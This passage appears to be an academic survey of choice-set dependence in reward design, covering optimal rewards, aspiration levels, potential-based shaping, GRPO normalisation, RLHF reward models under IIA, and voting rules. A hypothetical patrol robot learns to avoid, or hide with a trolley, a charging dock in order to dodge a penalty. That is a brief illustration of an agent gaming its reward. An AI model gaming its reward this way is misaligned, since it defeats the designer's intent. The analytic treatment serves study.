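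A rejected option can also mislead someone by making the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose a man wants a luxury car only if it seems expensive enough to impress people. He values a Jaguar on its own at −1, because it doesn't quite seem expensive enough, and a cheap, roomy Kia at 2. When he sees them side by side, the contrast makes the Jaguar look far more expensive, and he values it at 4. He buys the Jaguar, and the dealer sells the Kia to someone else. Without the Kia for comparison, he values the Jaguar at −1 again.

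The buyer's separate valuations are the better guide to what is good for him, because he misjudged the Jaguar based on what stood next to it and now has to live with it on its own. Someone could still defend his choice as sensible given how he saw the cars at the time, and his preferences may be complete and transitive, so the usual tests of consistency wouldn't show anything wrong. He could also cheer himself up by remembering the Kia, but that is like defending a bad investment by pointing to the money already spent, and it won't help much if he would now gladly trade the Jaguar away at a small loss. If he had foreseen his disappointment, he could have bought the Kia instead.

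The diner who refuses the steak does not make this mistake, because her craving for it lasts through the meal. The salad may be worth 10 to her on its own, but 7 is the correct value for her meal at a restaurant that also serves steak.

Feelings about choosing can also favour a longer menu. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2024), a person uses her own ideals to compare her choice with a reference option on the menu. Suppose that, by those ideals, she rates coffee 5 and beer 1. If the reference is the best option, choosing coffee is worth 0 and choosing beer −4, so she can feel guilt but never pride. If the reference is the worst option, choosing coffee is worth 4 and choosing beer 0, so she has a reason to keep beer on the menu in order to turn it down. Ji argues that even complete knowledge of such feelings may not determine how someone else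 should respond to them. A parent may know that her child will feel guilty about skipping a chore and still leave the choice to the child, because she thinks the guilt will do the child good.

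## Whether a reward function should depend on rejected options

A reward that depends on rejected options is easy to write, and an agent with poor information may choose better with it than with the designer's objective. But it also affects which menus the agent prefers. For example, a penalty for refusing steak can improve the agent's choices when steak is offered, but can also lead it to avoid menus that offer steak. The designer then has to offset that effect or find another way to improve the choices.

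### When the best reward differs from the objective

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first set out a framework for choosing an agent's reward separately from the designer's objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function as

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)].

Here h is everything that happens in the agent's life when it learns from reward r, and F(h) is the designer's score for that life. The average is over the environments the agent might face. If the designer's objective is one of the candidate rewards, the best candidate scores at least as high as the objective. It can score higher only if the agent is limited in some way, because an agent that always found the best course of action would do best with the objective itself.

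Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions on an agent that learns by trial and error in a grid of 36 squares, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. An open box closes again after ten steps on average. The designer's score is the number of meals. The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening a box as well as for eating. With it, the agent learned to run back and forth between the boxes, whereas with the best reward function based on meals alone, it mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

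The best reward function also depended on food the agent hadn't eaten. In the version where food was available throughout, a meal earned 0.7 if the other box was open and 0.3 if it was closed and therefore still full, although the designer valued every meal equally. This resembles choice-set dependence, but the other box was several steps away, so the agent couldn't have chosen its food at that moment.

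The best reward also depends on how long the agent has to learn. In an example from Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), an agent can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 each. Fishing is much harder to learn. The agent with the best reward got almost all of its score from worms in lives of up to 25,000 steps and from fish in lives of 26,000 steps or more. In lives longer than 40,000 steps, it scored about 450 points more than an agent with the designer's values as its reward, even with the most helpful constant added to those values.

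### Rewards that compare with an aspiration level

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, applied the framework to rewards that involve comparison. Their agents use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. Each agent's reward is

w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ),

where r is the objective reward. The second term compares r with what the agent expected, and the third compares it with an aspiration level ρ that the designer sets. The weights range from 0 to 1.

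The agents live on a grid with walls, and each step on the food square earns an objective reward of 1. Poison squares give a reward of −1, and sinkholes are hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with a range of aspiration levels, in 100 versions of each environment. The table gives the average objective reward over a lifetime for the best agent of each type.

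| Environment | Objective only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moves to a random square after eating | under 103 | under 103 | 103 | 130 |

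Comparison helps an agent find food at the far end of a row of four squares. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the agent's reward on an empty square is −0.95, so it soon rates the squares it has visited below zero. Unvisited squares keep their starting estimate of zero, so the agent keeps moving to new ones until it finds the food. An agent that learns only from the objective rates every empty square at zero and wanders at random.

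Comparison also helps when the food moves. An agent that has received a reward of 1 at every step values the food square at about 100, so it takes a long time to give up on the square once the food has gone. With the aspiration level, the agent values the square at only about 5 and receives a reward of −0.95 for each visit after the food moves, so it gives up sooner.

These gains don't show that choice-set dependence helps. The agent compares its reward with an aspiration level, ρ, not with any particular option it rejected, and the designer subtracts the same ρ on every menu.

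A fixed ρ changes only the agent's starting point. Q-learning discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, which was 0.99 here. Take the agent with comparison only and w₃ = 1, and define P(s, a) = Q(s, a) + ρ/(1 − γ). Substituting P into the learning rule cancels ρ and leaves the rule for an agent that learns from r alone but starts with every estimate at ρ/(1 − γ). With ρ = 0.9, every estimate starts at 90, while staying at the food forever is worth 100. The agent explores because its initial estimates for untried actions are optimistic.

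Dubey and colleagues report that, in a supplementary test, comparison could not be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. For a fixed aspiration level, this result is hard to reconcile with the algebra unless the starting estimates they tried differed from ρ/(1 − γ). The algebra also implies that their objective-only agent was at a disadvantage, because its estimates always started at zero while the designer could tune ρ for the other agents. The expectation term differs from a fixed aspiration level because it changes as the agent learns.

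### High aspirations and similar options

On the large grid, comparison alone could make the agent avoid the food. Dubey and colleagues studied this in a simpler version where the agent returns to its starting square each time it eats. Each return gave the agent a slightly negative reward, so its estimate of the starting square's value kept falling. Eating sent the agent back to that square, so it learned to take three steps to reach the food from the square next to it, even though one step was enough.

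The agent stayed hungry because its estimates hadn't settled, not because it had a considered preference for hunger. The same deduction applies on every square, so a detour can't reduce the total in the long run. On the row of four squares, the same aversion appeared by step 60 and had gone by step 100. On the large grid, adding the expectation term raised the score from 132 to 145, and so did lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life.

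In another set of experiments, the agent chose 5,000 times among ten options with random payoffs. The best option had an average payoff of 1, and the others averaged between −1 and 0.9. Agents with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 earned 4,649, compared with 4,384 for agents that learned from the payoffs alone. Agents whose aspiration level was raised in steps earned 4,796. But a standard algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried earned 4,876 without any comparison in its reward.

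When the options were very similar, with averages from 0.87 to 0.97, comparison had no benefit. Agents with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,786 and those without one earned 4,792. The agent's own reward was still much lower with the comparison. If that reward measures happiness, as Dubey and colleagues tentatively suggest, the agent would be unhappy without earning any more.

When the average payoffs drifted over time, a fixed aspiration level reduced the total payoff from 32,220 to 30,880, while one that rose at every step increased it to 34,609. The rising level also made the agent's own reward fall throughout its life, even though the agent earned more for the designer.

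### A penalty that changes the route

Since the state can include the menu, an ordinary reward function R(s, a) can penalise the agent for rejecting a particular option. For example, a designer could subtract 2 whenever that option is available and the agent does something else. But the agent has to be able to detect the option to learn from the penalty. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for a designer who observes more than the agent does. Such a designer could penalise the agent for passing up options it can't see, but the agent couldn't connect the penalty with anything it did.

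When an agent makes a series of choices, the penalty also affects choices other than the one it was meant to correct. Suppose a robot patrolling a building has a faulty battery gauge that makes it overrate continuing its patrol by 3 points. It first chooses between two corridors. One has a charging dock, where it can recharge or keep patrolling, and the other has no dock.

| Corridor and action | Worth to the designer | Robot's estimate |
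|---|---|---|
| Dock corridor, recharge | 9 | 9 |
| Dock corridor, keep patrolling | 7 | 10 |
| Plain corridor, keep patrolling | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The designer wants the robot to recharge when it sees the dock. She can use either a penalty of 2 for passing the dock or a bonus of 2 for using it, since both change the difference in reward between the two actions by 2.

| Adjustment | Dock corridor, to the robot | Plain corridor, to the robot | What the robot does | Designer gets |
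|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 | Enters the dock corridor and keeps patrolling | 7 |
| Penalty of 2 for passing the dock | 9 | 9.5 | Takes the plain corridor | 6.5 |
| Bonus of 2 for recharging | 11 | 9.5 | Enters the dock corridor and recharges | 9 |

The penalty would make the robot recharge if it were already in the dock corridor. But the robot takes the other corridor, and the designer ends up worse off than with no penalty.

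The robot might also remove the dock from the menu. Suppose it can push a trolley in front of the dock before it enters the corridor, which lowers its own reward and the designer's payoff by 0.3 each. It then expects 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 from the dock corridor, compared with 9.5 from the plain one. So it hides the dock and keeps patrolling, and the designer gets 6.7.

Let x be the option the agent rates highest on a menu, z the salient option it would reject without a penalty or bonus, and g the difference between its estimates of their values. A penalty of k for rejecting z lowers the menu's value to the agent by the smaller of k and g. A bonus of b for accepting z raises the menu's value by b − g if b is larger than g, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid menus that include z, and a bonus larger than g gives it a reason to seek them out.

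The bonus worked well in the table because the robot needed to recharge. Suppose that on another day the robot knows its battery is full, and reaching the nearest dock takes a detour that loses it 1 point. Recharging would achieve nothing, but the robot still goes, because it gains 2 points from the bonus and loses only 1 on the detour. Singh and colleagues saw something similar with the boxes. Some of their reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more often than the best reward function did, but the agent then didn't take the time to eat the food.

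A designer who tested the two adjustments only in the dock corridor would find them equally good. The optimal reward framework avoids that mistake as long as F scores the whole patrol. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) automates a similar check. The designer supplies an extra reward, and the method adjusts that reward's weight according to how well the trained agent does on the original objective. If the extra reward makes the agent do worse on that objective, the weight can fall to zero.

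### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 that a designer can add certain rewards without changing which behaviour is best. She gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The agent collects the potential of a state when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves. Over a whole life the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the agent started, provided the potential is zero at the end. No route can earn more of the added reward than any other.

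With a potential of 2 for the dock corridor and no discounting, the robot gains 2 on entering and loses 2 on leaving, whether or not it recharges. The potential therefore gives it no new incentive to seek the corridor, avoid it, or recharge there. If the robot plans the whole patrol using its faulty estimates, it still passes the dock. Adding the potential to the penalty wouldn't solve the problem, since the penalty would still make the dock corridor worth less than the plain one.

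Potential-based shaping is therefore safe for hints that help an agent learn, but it can't correct a choice that the agent would keep getting wrong. Gupta and colleagues also point out that Q-learning with a potential makes exactly the same updates as Q-learning that has no potential but starts from different estimates. A fixed aspiration level has the same effect as a constant potential of ρ/(1 − γ), which is why it changed only the starting estimates of Dubey and colleagues' agent. For methods that adjust the agent's policy directly, Gupta and colleagues prove that a potential leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

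Sorg shows that for some limited agents even the best potential works less well than the best reward. The potential depends on the environment and the objective, whereas the most useful reward also depends on what the agent does badly. For instance, an agent that has trouble predicting part of its environment may do better with a penalty for going there.

### Correcting the level

The designer can keep the penalty and add a second adjustment that makes the robot value each corridor correctly. This correction is derived from the model, not from experiments.

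Let M(A) be the value the agent expects on average from menu A, including any penalty or bonus. Let D(A) be the average value to the designer of what the agent actually picks from A. The designer adds

L(A) = D(A) − M(A)

to the reward for every option on the menu. The gaps between the options stay the same, so the agent's choice from A doesn't change. But the menu is now worth as much to the agent, on average, as it is to the designer.

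| Menu | M(A) with the penalty | D(A) | Correction L(A) | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock corridor | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Plain corridor | 9.5 | 6.5 | −3 | 6.5 |

The robot now enters the dock corridor and recharges. The correction applies to the plain corridor, which has no dock and no penalty, because the robot overrates that menu. If the designer uses the bonus instead, the dock corridor needs a correction of 9 − 11 = −2. Recharging is then worth 9 to the robot and passing the dock is worth 8, as with the penalty.

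To apply the correction, the designer has to recognise each menu. She also has to know how the agent chooses from it, what those choices are worth to her on average, and what the agent expects to get. She can estimate these from trial runs, without knowing the best action on each occasion. If the agent makes several decisions in a row, she has to start with the last one, because the value of an early menu depends on what the agent will do later.

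The calculation is simpler if the robot learns a corridor's value from the rewards it receives there. Suppose those rewards match the designer's objective apart from the penalty of 2, and the robot passes the dock on 20% of its visits. The penalty then lowers its average reward in the corridor by 0.4. Adding 0.4 to the reward for both actions restores the average and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

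The 20% will change as the robot learns, so the designer has to keep updating the correction. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, develops methods for a related problem, in which an expert adapts the reward to the learner's current policy. A correction based on the average day may also send the robot down the wrong corridor when it can tell before setting out that the day is unusual.

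*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a designer adds rewards to steer an agent with its own goals, small errors in the designer's model of the agent can matter a lot. The agent's behaviour can switch abruptly as the reward changes, and the result may depend on how the agent breaks ties. In the patrol example, a correction of −0.4 to the plain corridor has no effect, and one of −0.5 makes the robot indifferent between the corridors. At −0.6, the designer's outcome jumps from 6.5 to 9. The full correction of −3 leaves a wide margin for error.

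### Scores that depend on other sampled answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a method for training language models that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a reward r scores each one. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

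An answer that earns 1 point therefore has a larger advantage if the others earn 0 than if most of them earn 1 too. Subtracting the mean doesn't make the model's preferences depend on the menu, although the effect resembles choice-set dependence. The other answers are samples that the training program uses for comparison. They aren't in the model's input while it writes, and they aren't options that it rejected.

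Subtracting the group mean from each reward doesn't change what training favours on average. In a group of G answers, an answer's reward minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between its reward and the mean reward of the other answers. The others' mean doesn't depend on this answer, so the same amount is subtracted whichever answer the model gives. That has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Training still favours answers with a high average reward, and the comparison only makes the updates less noisy.

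This also doesn't give the model a reason to avoid hard questions, since it doesn't choose which questions it gets in training. If one answer contains a series of actions, the training program compares the rewards for complete series, so an early action that leads to a better menu still gets credit.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training favours. The table shows the effect for groups of eight answers, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

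| Right answers in the group | Right answer, mean subtracted | Wrong answer, mean subtracted | Right answer, after dividing | Wrong answer, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), point out that dividing by the spread of a group's rewards gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because rewards vary least on those questions. They propose leaving the division out. Davis and Recht, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), show that when answers are either right or wrong, training with the division maximises the arcsine of the square root of p for each question, instead of p itself, where p is the chance of a right answer. With large groups, a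 small improvement on a question the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time.

This changes the priorities between questions, but a higher p is still better on any single question. When rewards can take more than two values, dividing by the standard deviation can also change which approach to a question training favours. Suppose a cautious approach always earns 5, while a risky one earns 15 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6. In a group of two, the division gives the better answer an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. The cautious approach wins 60% of its comparisons with the risky one, so training moves towards it even though its average reward is lower. If training subtracts the mean without dividing, it moves towards the risky approach.

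### Giving the agent better information

In the patrol example, the designer could fix the battery gauge. The robot would then assign a value of 9 to recharging, 7 to passing the dock and 6.5 to the plain corridor. It would enter the dock corridor and recharge without any penalty, bonus or correction. It would also handle unusual days better, because it could detect when its battery was full.

Improving an agent's information may take more work than adding a line to the reward function, but the potential gain is often larger. In Samuelson and Swinkels's fourth example, the two best utilities recovered only about a quarter of what the agent lost through poor information. In Dubey and colleagues' test with ten distinct options, better exploration helped more than the best aspiration level.

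The agent may also lack information about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent treat its reward function as evidence about the designer's true objective. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is weaker evidence of what she wants in situations she didn't consider. Their agent infers which objectives could have led her to write it, and plans cautiously where those objectives differ. Their experiments suggest that this can reduce the side effects of a badly specified reward.

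A patrol robot built this way could consider why its designer penalised passing a dock. If she tested the penalty only in corridors with docks, the penalty is much better evidence that she wants the robot to recharge than that she wants it to avoid docks. The robot would then have less reason to take the corridor without docks, but it would need a good model of how designers write rewards to make this inference.

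A penalty for rejecting an option is most useful when the designer can't give the agent better information and the agent has little control over which menus it faces. If the patrol route always goes past the dock, the penalty of 2 makes the robot recharge and raises the designer's outcome from 7 to 9.

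## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Many designers ask people to choose between examples of what an agent might do, and train a model to predict those choices, instead of writing a reward function by hand. For language models, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to give preferred answers higher scores, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. An answer's score doesn't depend on which other answers are available, although the annotators' choices may have depended on the alternatives they saw.

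### How pairwise judgements become scores

A reward model takes a prompt and one answer y, and returns a score r(y). The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)].

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the gap that best fits that pair is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

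The formula is Luce's rule for a menu of two, with exp r(y) as the weight of each answer. To extend it to longer menus, developers add the weights of the other answers to the denominator. The odds of A over B then depend only on the gap between their scores, so IIA holds.

When every menu has two answers, no third answer can shift the odds, but the formula still restricts how the odds for different pairs relate. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds of preferring A to C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which means 69% should prefer A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the formula assumes preferences are transitive and depend only on differences in reward, and that both assumptions fail in practice. A group can have a Condorcet cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. No set of scores can then agree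 with the majority on every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

Human comparisons, like other choices from a menu, can't show whether the menu raises or lowers the value of all its options equally. If seeing two answers side by side makes an annotator less satisfied with both by the same amount, her choice between them won't show it. Many users, unlike the annotator, will see only one answer.

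### Near-duplicates on longer menus

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of text preferences that violate IIA. A language model guesses someone's favourite pet, and half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers between two words and leave "dog" at a half, but a model that satisfies IIA and scores all three words equally gives each a third. This is the problem of the train and the two buses, and it is common in language because most answers have many near-equivalents.

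Training on human comparisons can make a reward model favour an answer that most people don't want. Xu and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, here called detailed and short. In it, 60% of annotators want a detailed answer, 40% want a short one, and nobody minds which of two detailed answers they get.

| Answers on the menu | Each detailed answer | Short answer | Fitted score of short minus detailed |
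|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed, one short | 60% | 40% | ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 |
| Two detailed, one short | 30% | 40% | ln(0.4/0.3) = +0.29 |

When annotators choose among two detailed answers and a short one, those who want detail split their choices between the two detailed answers. The reward model scores the short answer higher than either detailed one, and a language model trained on that score learns to write short answers. Each annotator's tastes are fixed, so this error can occur even when what people value doesn't depend on the choice set.

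Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for menus that a language model fills at random. The reward model favours the less popular kind if the popular kind's average share of the answers, on menus that include both kinds, is larger than the share of people who prefer it. In their simulations, the language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and 60% of people prefer it. Their formula then gives these averages:

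| Answers on the menu | Popular kind's average share on mixed menus | Kind with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Popular |
| 3 | 60% | Tie |
| 4 | 66% | Unpopular |
| 10 | 78% | Unpopular |

The usual pairwise method is only mildly affected because a mixed pair has one answer of each kind, so the popular kind needs only a majority to get the higher score. On longer menus, the problem gets worse if the language model already writes the popular kind more often, because those answers compete with each other.

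Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered it briefly, and GPT-4 gave more information. The researchers simulated annotators by asking GPT-4 to choose between answers, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the menu had one GPT-4 answer or three. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. A model trained on menus with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer did worse than guessing, because GPT-4 answers made up 75% of each menu but were chosen only about 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues report results for only this prompt, but they say other prompts gave similar results.

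They suggest that converting a choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices might help. Whether it does depends on what annotators report. In the example with two detailed answers and one short one, suppose developers record only each annotator's favourite and count it as beating each of the others. The 60 of 100 annotators who want detail each produce one win for a detailed answer over the short one, while the other 40 each produce two wins for the short answer. The short answer leads by 80 to 60, and the fitted gap is the same as before. If annotators instead rank all three answers, those who want detail put both detailed answers above the short one. The detailed answers lead by 120 to 80, which reflects the 60% majority.

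Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model write each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and uses the probability the model assigns to an answer as that answer's weight in the choice formula. Suppose there are 10 ways to word the answer that 60% of people prefer and 100 ways to word the other. To match the pairwise choices, each wording of the popular answer must be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The popular answer's total probability is then only

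10 × 1.5 / (10 × 1.5 + 100) = 13%.

Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long answer usually has more possible wordings than a short one. They prove a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration. The standard pipeline avoids this problem because it looks for answers with high scores and doesn't use the scores as probabilities.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding an answer which everyone values exactly as much as an existing one should not change the learned reward function. The corresponding rule for elections requires only that the winner stay the same, while this one applies to the scores of all the answers.

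### Adding up people who disagree

In voting theory, IIA is a different condition that applies to rules for combining many people's rankings. It requires that the group's choice between two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. A rule can violate this condition even if no voter's preference between the two options ever changes.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates choice-set dependence with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If the only colours are red and blue, blue wins three to two. Adding green doesn't change anyone's ranking of red against blue.

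They rely on an earlier theorem that RLHF with the Bradley-Terry formula effectively ranks options by the Borda count, in which each option gets a point for every rival that each voter ranks below it. With three colours, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these five people, with equally many comparisons of each pair, shows where the error comes from:

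| Comparison | People's actual preference | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

Red's unanimous win over green raises its score so much that the model wrongly predicts that red beats blue. The result also depends on which comparisons developers collect. In this example, blue gets the higher score once comparisons of red with blue make up more than half of the data.

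Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from these preferences. After standard RLHF with red and blue as the options, it almost always answered "blue". After the same training with green as a third option, it almost always answered "red".

One proposed alternative to standard RLHF is to use maximal lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each answer, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery would beat, on average, in a majority vote. If one answer beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. If preferences among three colours form a symmetrical cycle, each colour gets a third. A model trained by a method that approximates a maximal lottery answered "blue" whether or not green was an option, and divided its answers about evenly when preferences were cyclic. In the cyclic case, a model trained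 with standard RLHF chose green, even though green was no more popular than the other two colours.

This experiment shows that a known property of the voting rule carries over to a trained language model, but with three colours and invented voters, it can't show how often real data have the problem. Whether red is the wrong answer is also debatable, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five voters rank blue last. A supporter of the Borda count could argue that green is relevant because its place in the rankings is evidence of how strongly people feel. The two who prefer red put green between red and blue, while the three who prefer blue put nothing between blue and red. But this evidence is easy to distort, since adding several shades of green would make the first group's preference look stronger without changing how they feel. Majority rule avoids that distortion by ignoring strength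 of feeling, so a slight preference held by three people outweighs a strong one held by two.

### What the person could have chosen

In the cases discussed so far, the developers knew exactly which answers the annotator rejected, but a robot that learns by watching someone has to guess which options the person rejected. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a menu that may not be visible. If someone compares two of the robot's possible routes, the menu is those two routes. If she demonstrates a route, the menu is every route she could have demonstrated. If she switches the robot off, the menu consists of switching it off and doing nothing.

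The robot links each option to a behaviour that it can evaluate. Switching it off, for example, corresponds to following its route up to that moment and then standing still. It assumes that a person with reward function r chooses option c from menu C with probability

exp[β r(c)] / sum over c′ in C of exp[β r(c′)],

where a higher β means that she chooses the best option more reliably. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward functions make her choice likely. The menu affects what the robot infers, but r has the same value for an option on every menu, so the model satisfies IIA.

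If the robot assumes the wrong menu, it can draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice a cheaper packet with more nuts. Suppose the packet she wants is worth 1 and the other 0, and β is 2. Suppose also that the robot thinks she is equally likely to want either packet. If it assumes that she saw both, the probability it assigns to her wanting the flashy one rises from 50% to 88%. If it knows that she saw only the flashy one, her purchase is no evidence of which packet she wants, and the probability stays at 50%.

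Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids where a robot had to learn how much a person wanted to avoid lava and long routes. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's actual menu. The "best option" here is the best one on either the actual menu or the assumed one.

| Menu the robot assumed | Was the best option available to the person? | Average regret |
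|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every case because the robot usually chose the same route despite its mistake. In the first two averages, losses and gains cancel. If the person would choose the same option from either menu, swapping the real and assumed menus turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

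In the last case, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. Suppose she has only two long routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. If the robot assumes she could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, it infers that she likes lava and long journeys. Regret in one simulation reached 24.7.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long menu when in doubt, since this makes the worst case less likely. The robot in the peanut example erred by assuming too long a menu, but they would accept modest errors like that one to avoid rarer and much larger ones. They also drew most of the menus in their simulations at random, while people tend to overlook options for systematic reasons.

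Knowing the menu isn't enough to infer a person's preferences if she is tempted. Milli (2022) applies Gul and Pesendorfer's model to this problem in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*. If a diner prefers salad but gives in to steak when both are available, a robot that learns only from what she eats will conclude that she prefers steak.

Milli shows that a learner who ignores temptation can't recover the preferences a person has before it sets in. Asking the person to compare menus makes this possible, if she correctly foresees her own temptation. For example, if she expects steak to tempt her, she would prefer a menu with only salad to one that also offers steak. With n items, Milli's method needs a number of comparisons proportional to n² log n, or n log n for an approximate answer. Comparing every pair of menus would take far more, because the number of possible menus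 doubles with each new item.

### Scores that depend on the other options

A designer can also let the scores themselves vary with the menu. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, give each option several basic scores, F₁ to Fₙ, and combine them. In its basic form, the value of option x on menu A is

sum over i of wᵢ(A) × μ(Fᵢ(x) − rᵢ(A)).

Here rᵢ(A) is a reference point set by the menu, such as the average score. The function μ can weight shortfalls from the reference point more heavily than gains above it. The weights wᵢ(A) let a feature matter more on some menus than on others. With enough basic scores, such a model can reproduce any pattern of choices, including reversals.

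Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their model on online choices of flights, hotels and news stories, with at most 10 or 12 options on a menu. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which a model predicted the user's choice.

| Choices | Set-dependent model | Best model with fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 45.4% | 40.3% |
| Hotels | 31.5% | 31.3% |
| News | 38.0% | 37.7% |

The standard errors were between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, so only the gain on flights is clearly more than noise. That gain required both varying weights and varying reference points, since models with only one of the two did no better than the best fixed scores. A more general neural network that could respond to the whole menu in any way also predicted only 40.4% of the flight choices correctly.

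A model that takes the menu as input can predict choices better even if no individual's values depend on the menu. The data included little information about users, and the available flights may have indicated who was searching. A business traveller and a family on holiday could see different menus and have different tastes, so the model could use the menu to infer which of them is choosing.

*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses models from economics and marketing to train language models on ranked choices, and claims to be the first work to apply discrete choice theory to aligning language models. Training on ranked choices doesn't by itself remove the IIA assumption, because the multinomial logit, a standard discrete choice model, satisfies IIA. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines where Luce's axiom fails in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from different language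 models.

### Reproducing the dependence, averaging it or removing it

Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B when they see only those two, but when they also see a third answer, C, only 40% of those who pick A or B pick A. The designer of a reward model can make the scores depend on which answers were shown, average over the shift, or treat it as a mistake.

Reproducing choice-set dependence in a reward model makes sense if users will choose from similar menus and want what they choose. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a customer service agent. A set-dependent reward model could predict which suggestion the agent will use. But if the system also writes the menu, training on these scores could teach it to add decoys, which are poor replies that make another reply look better. If the system writes only one answer, the designer has to decide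 which alternatives the reward model should score it against.

An ordinary reward model averages out choice-set dependence, whether or not the designer intends this. If a share q of the comparisons include C, the overall preference for A over B is (80 − 40q)%. The model scores A higher if C appears in fewer than three-quarters of the comparisons, and B higher if C appears in more. Averaging is reasonable if each menu is about as common in the data as it will be in use, or if the shifts are random and cancel out. Often nobody has chosen the mix of menus with either condition in mind.

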